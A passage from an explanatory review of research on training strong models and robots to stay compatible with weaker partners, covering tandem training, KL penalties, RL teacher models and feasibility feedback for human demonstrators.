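*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to written reasoning. A strong model and a frozen weaker one write a single solution together, with a coin flip deciding which model writes each word. Training reinforces the strong model's part in solutions that end correctly. In one test, the strong model had learned a special notation for arithmetic that the weaker model didn't use. Although the strong model was never told which notation to avoid, the share of its solutions using this notation fell from 99% to zero within 20 training updates, while its accuracy stayed above the weaker model's.

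Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared this approach with a KL penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition maths. A frozen copy of the starting model was both the weaker partner and the reference for the penalty. In the main test, the trained model and its partner alternated reasoning steps. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

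| Training | Alone | With the weaker partner | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.56 | 52.40 | 94.3% |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.001 | 55.24 | 52.09 | 94.3% |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.1 | 50.15 | 49.15 | 98.0% |
| Tandem training | 54.85 | 54.74 | 99.8% |

The small KL penalty made no visible difference, and the large one made the model easier to work with but less capable. With tandem training, the model kept nearly all its capability, and performance barely dropped when the partner joined in. Jiao and colleagues suggest this is because the KL penalty only compares probabilities on text the strong model wrote alone, whereas tandem training tests whether the pair can finish the problem.

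A KL penalty with a better weight might still match tandem training, since the two tested weights differ by a factor of 100. Each accuracy figure also has a standard error of about two points, though tandem training had the highest accuracy with the partner on all four benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues note that a successful handoff does not prove understanding, because the partner might correct errors or solve part of the problem on its own. They used no human partners and point out the lack of well-calibrated stand-ins for people at particular skill levels.

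A machine can also take over Hugh's role. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), a teacher model is given both a question and its solution, then writes an explanation for a student model. The teacher's reward rises when the explanation makes the solution more likely under the student. A KL term penalises steps to which the student would assign low probability if given only the question. The penalty depends on the largest divergence as well as the average, so one unexplained leap raises it even when the other steps are easy. A human teacher could use a similar score to find the step of a Sudoku solution that the system is least likely to reproduce.

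### People who adapt to the system

Robotics gives the clearest evidence that people can change their demonstrations to suit a machine. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) addresses almost the same problem as Christiano's block-stacking example, because people often move too quickly for the robot. Demonstrators hold a device shaped like the robot's gripper. One model estimates the command that would make the robot follow each movement, and another predicts where that command would take the robot. The further the prediction is from the person's movement, the less feasible the movement is.

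The handle vibrates when the person exceeds a limit on speed or position, and afterwards a colour-coded display shows which parts of the movement the robot could not follow. Training also gives less weight to movements the robot cannot perform. In experiments with 15 people and two tasks, imitation performance was more than 3.2 times as high with feasibility feedback as without it.

*ARCap* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used augmented reality and vibration to help novices stay within a robot's limits and avoid collisions. According to *FeasibleCap* (2026), this raised the success rate by over 40% when the robot replayed the demonstrations. Demonstrating simple movements can take little effort. In *ARMADA* (2024), a study of a similar system, each participant gave 45 demonstrations in a session of about 45 minutes. An hour-long Sudoku solution would take far more effort to redo each time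 Eva found a new difference.

In these systems, people adapt to the limits of the robot's body, which don't change as the robot learns. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the full game by having people adapt to what the robot had already learned. People often do the same task differently, for example by reaching across and then down for an object, or down and then across. A robot that learns from both can perform worse than one that learns from a single person.

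The robot starts with a policy made up of five networks, trained on one person's demonstrations. When a new person gives a demonstration, a light shows green if the action is close to what the policy predicts and red if it is not. When the five networks disagree, any action counts as compatible, because the robot still needs examples of those situations. If more than 5% of the actions are fully incompatible, the system rejects the demonstration and shows the person its three worst parts beside similar moments from the original demonstrations. The robot retrains its policy after each batch of accepted demonstrations.

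Demonstrations collected this way raised success rates by up to 25%, while demonstrations collected without the feedback lowered them by 20%. Both the users and the system adapt, and ordinary users could act on the feedback. However, the policy they adapted to came from another person controlling the same robot, so a shared method was certain to exist. The experiment doesn't show whether people could find a shared method with a system that solves the task in its own way.
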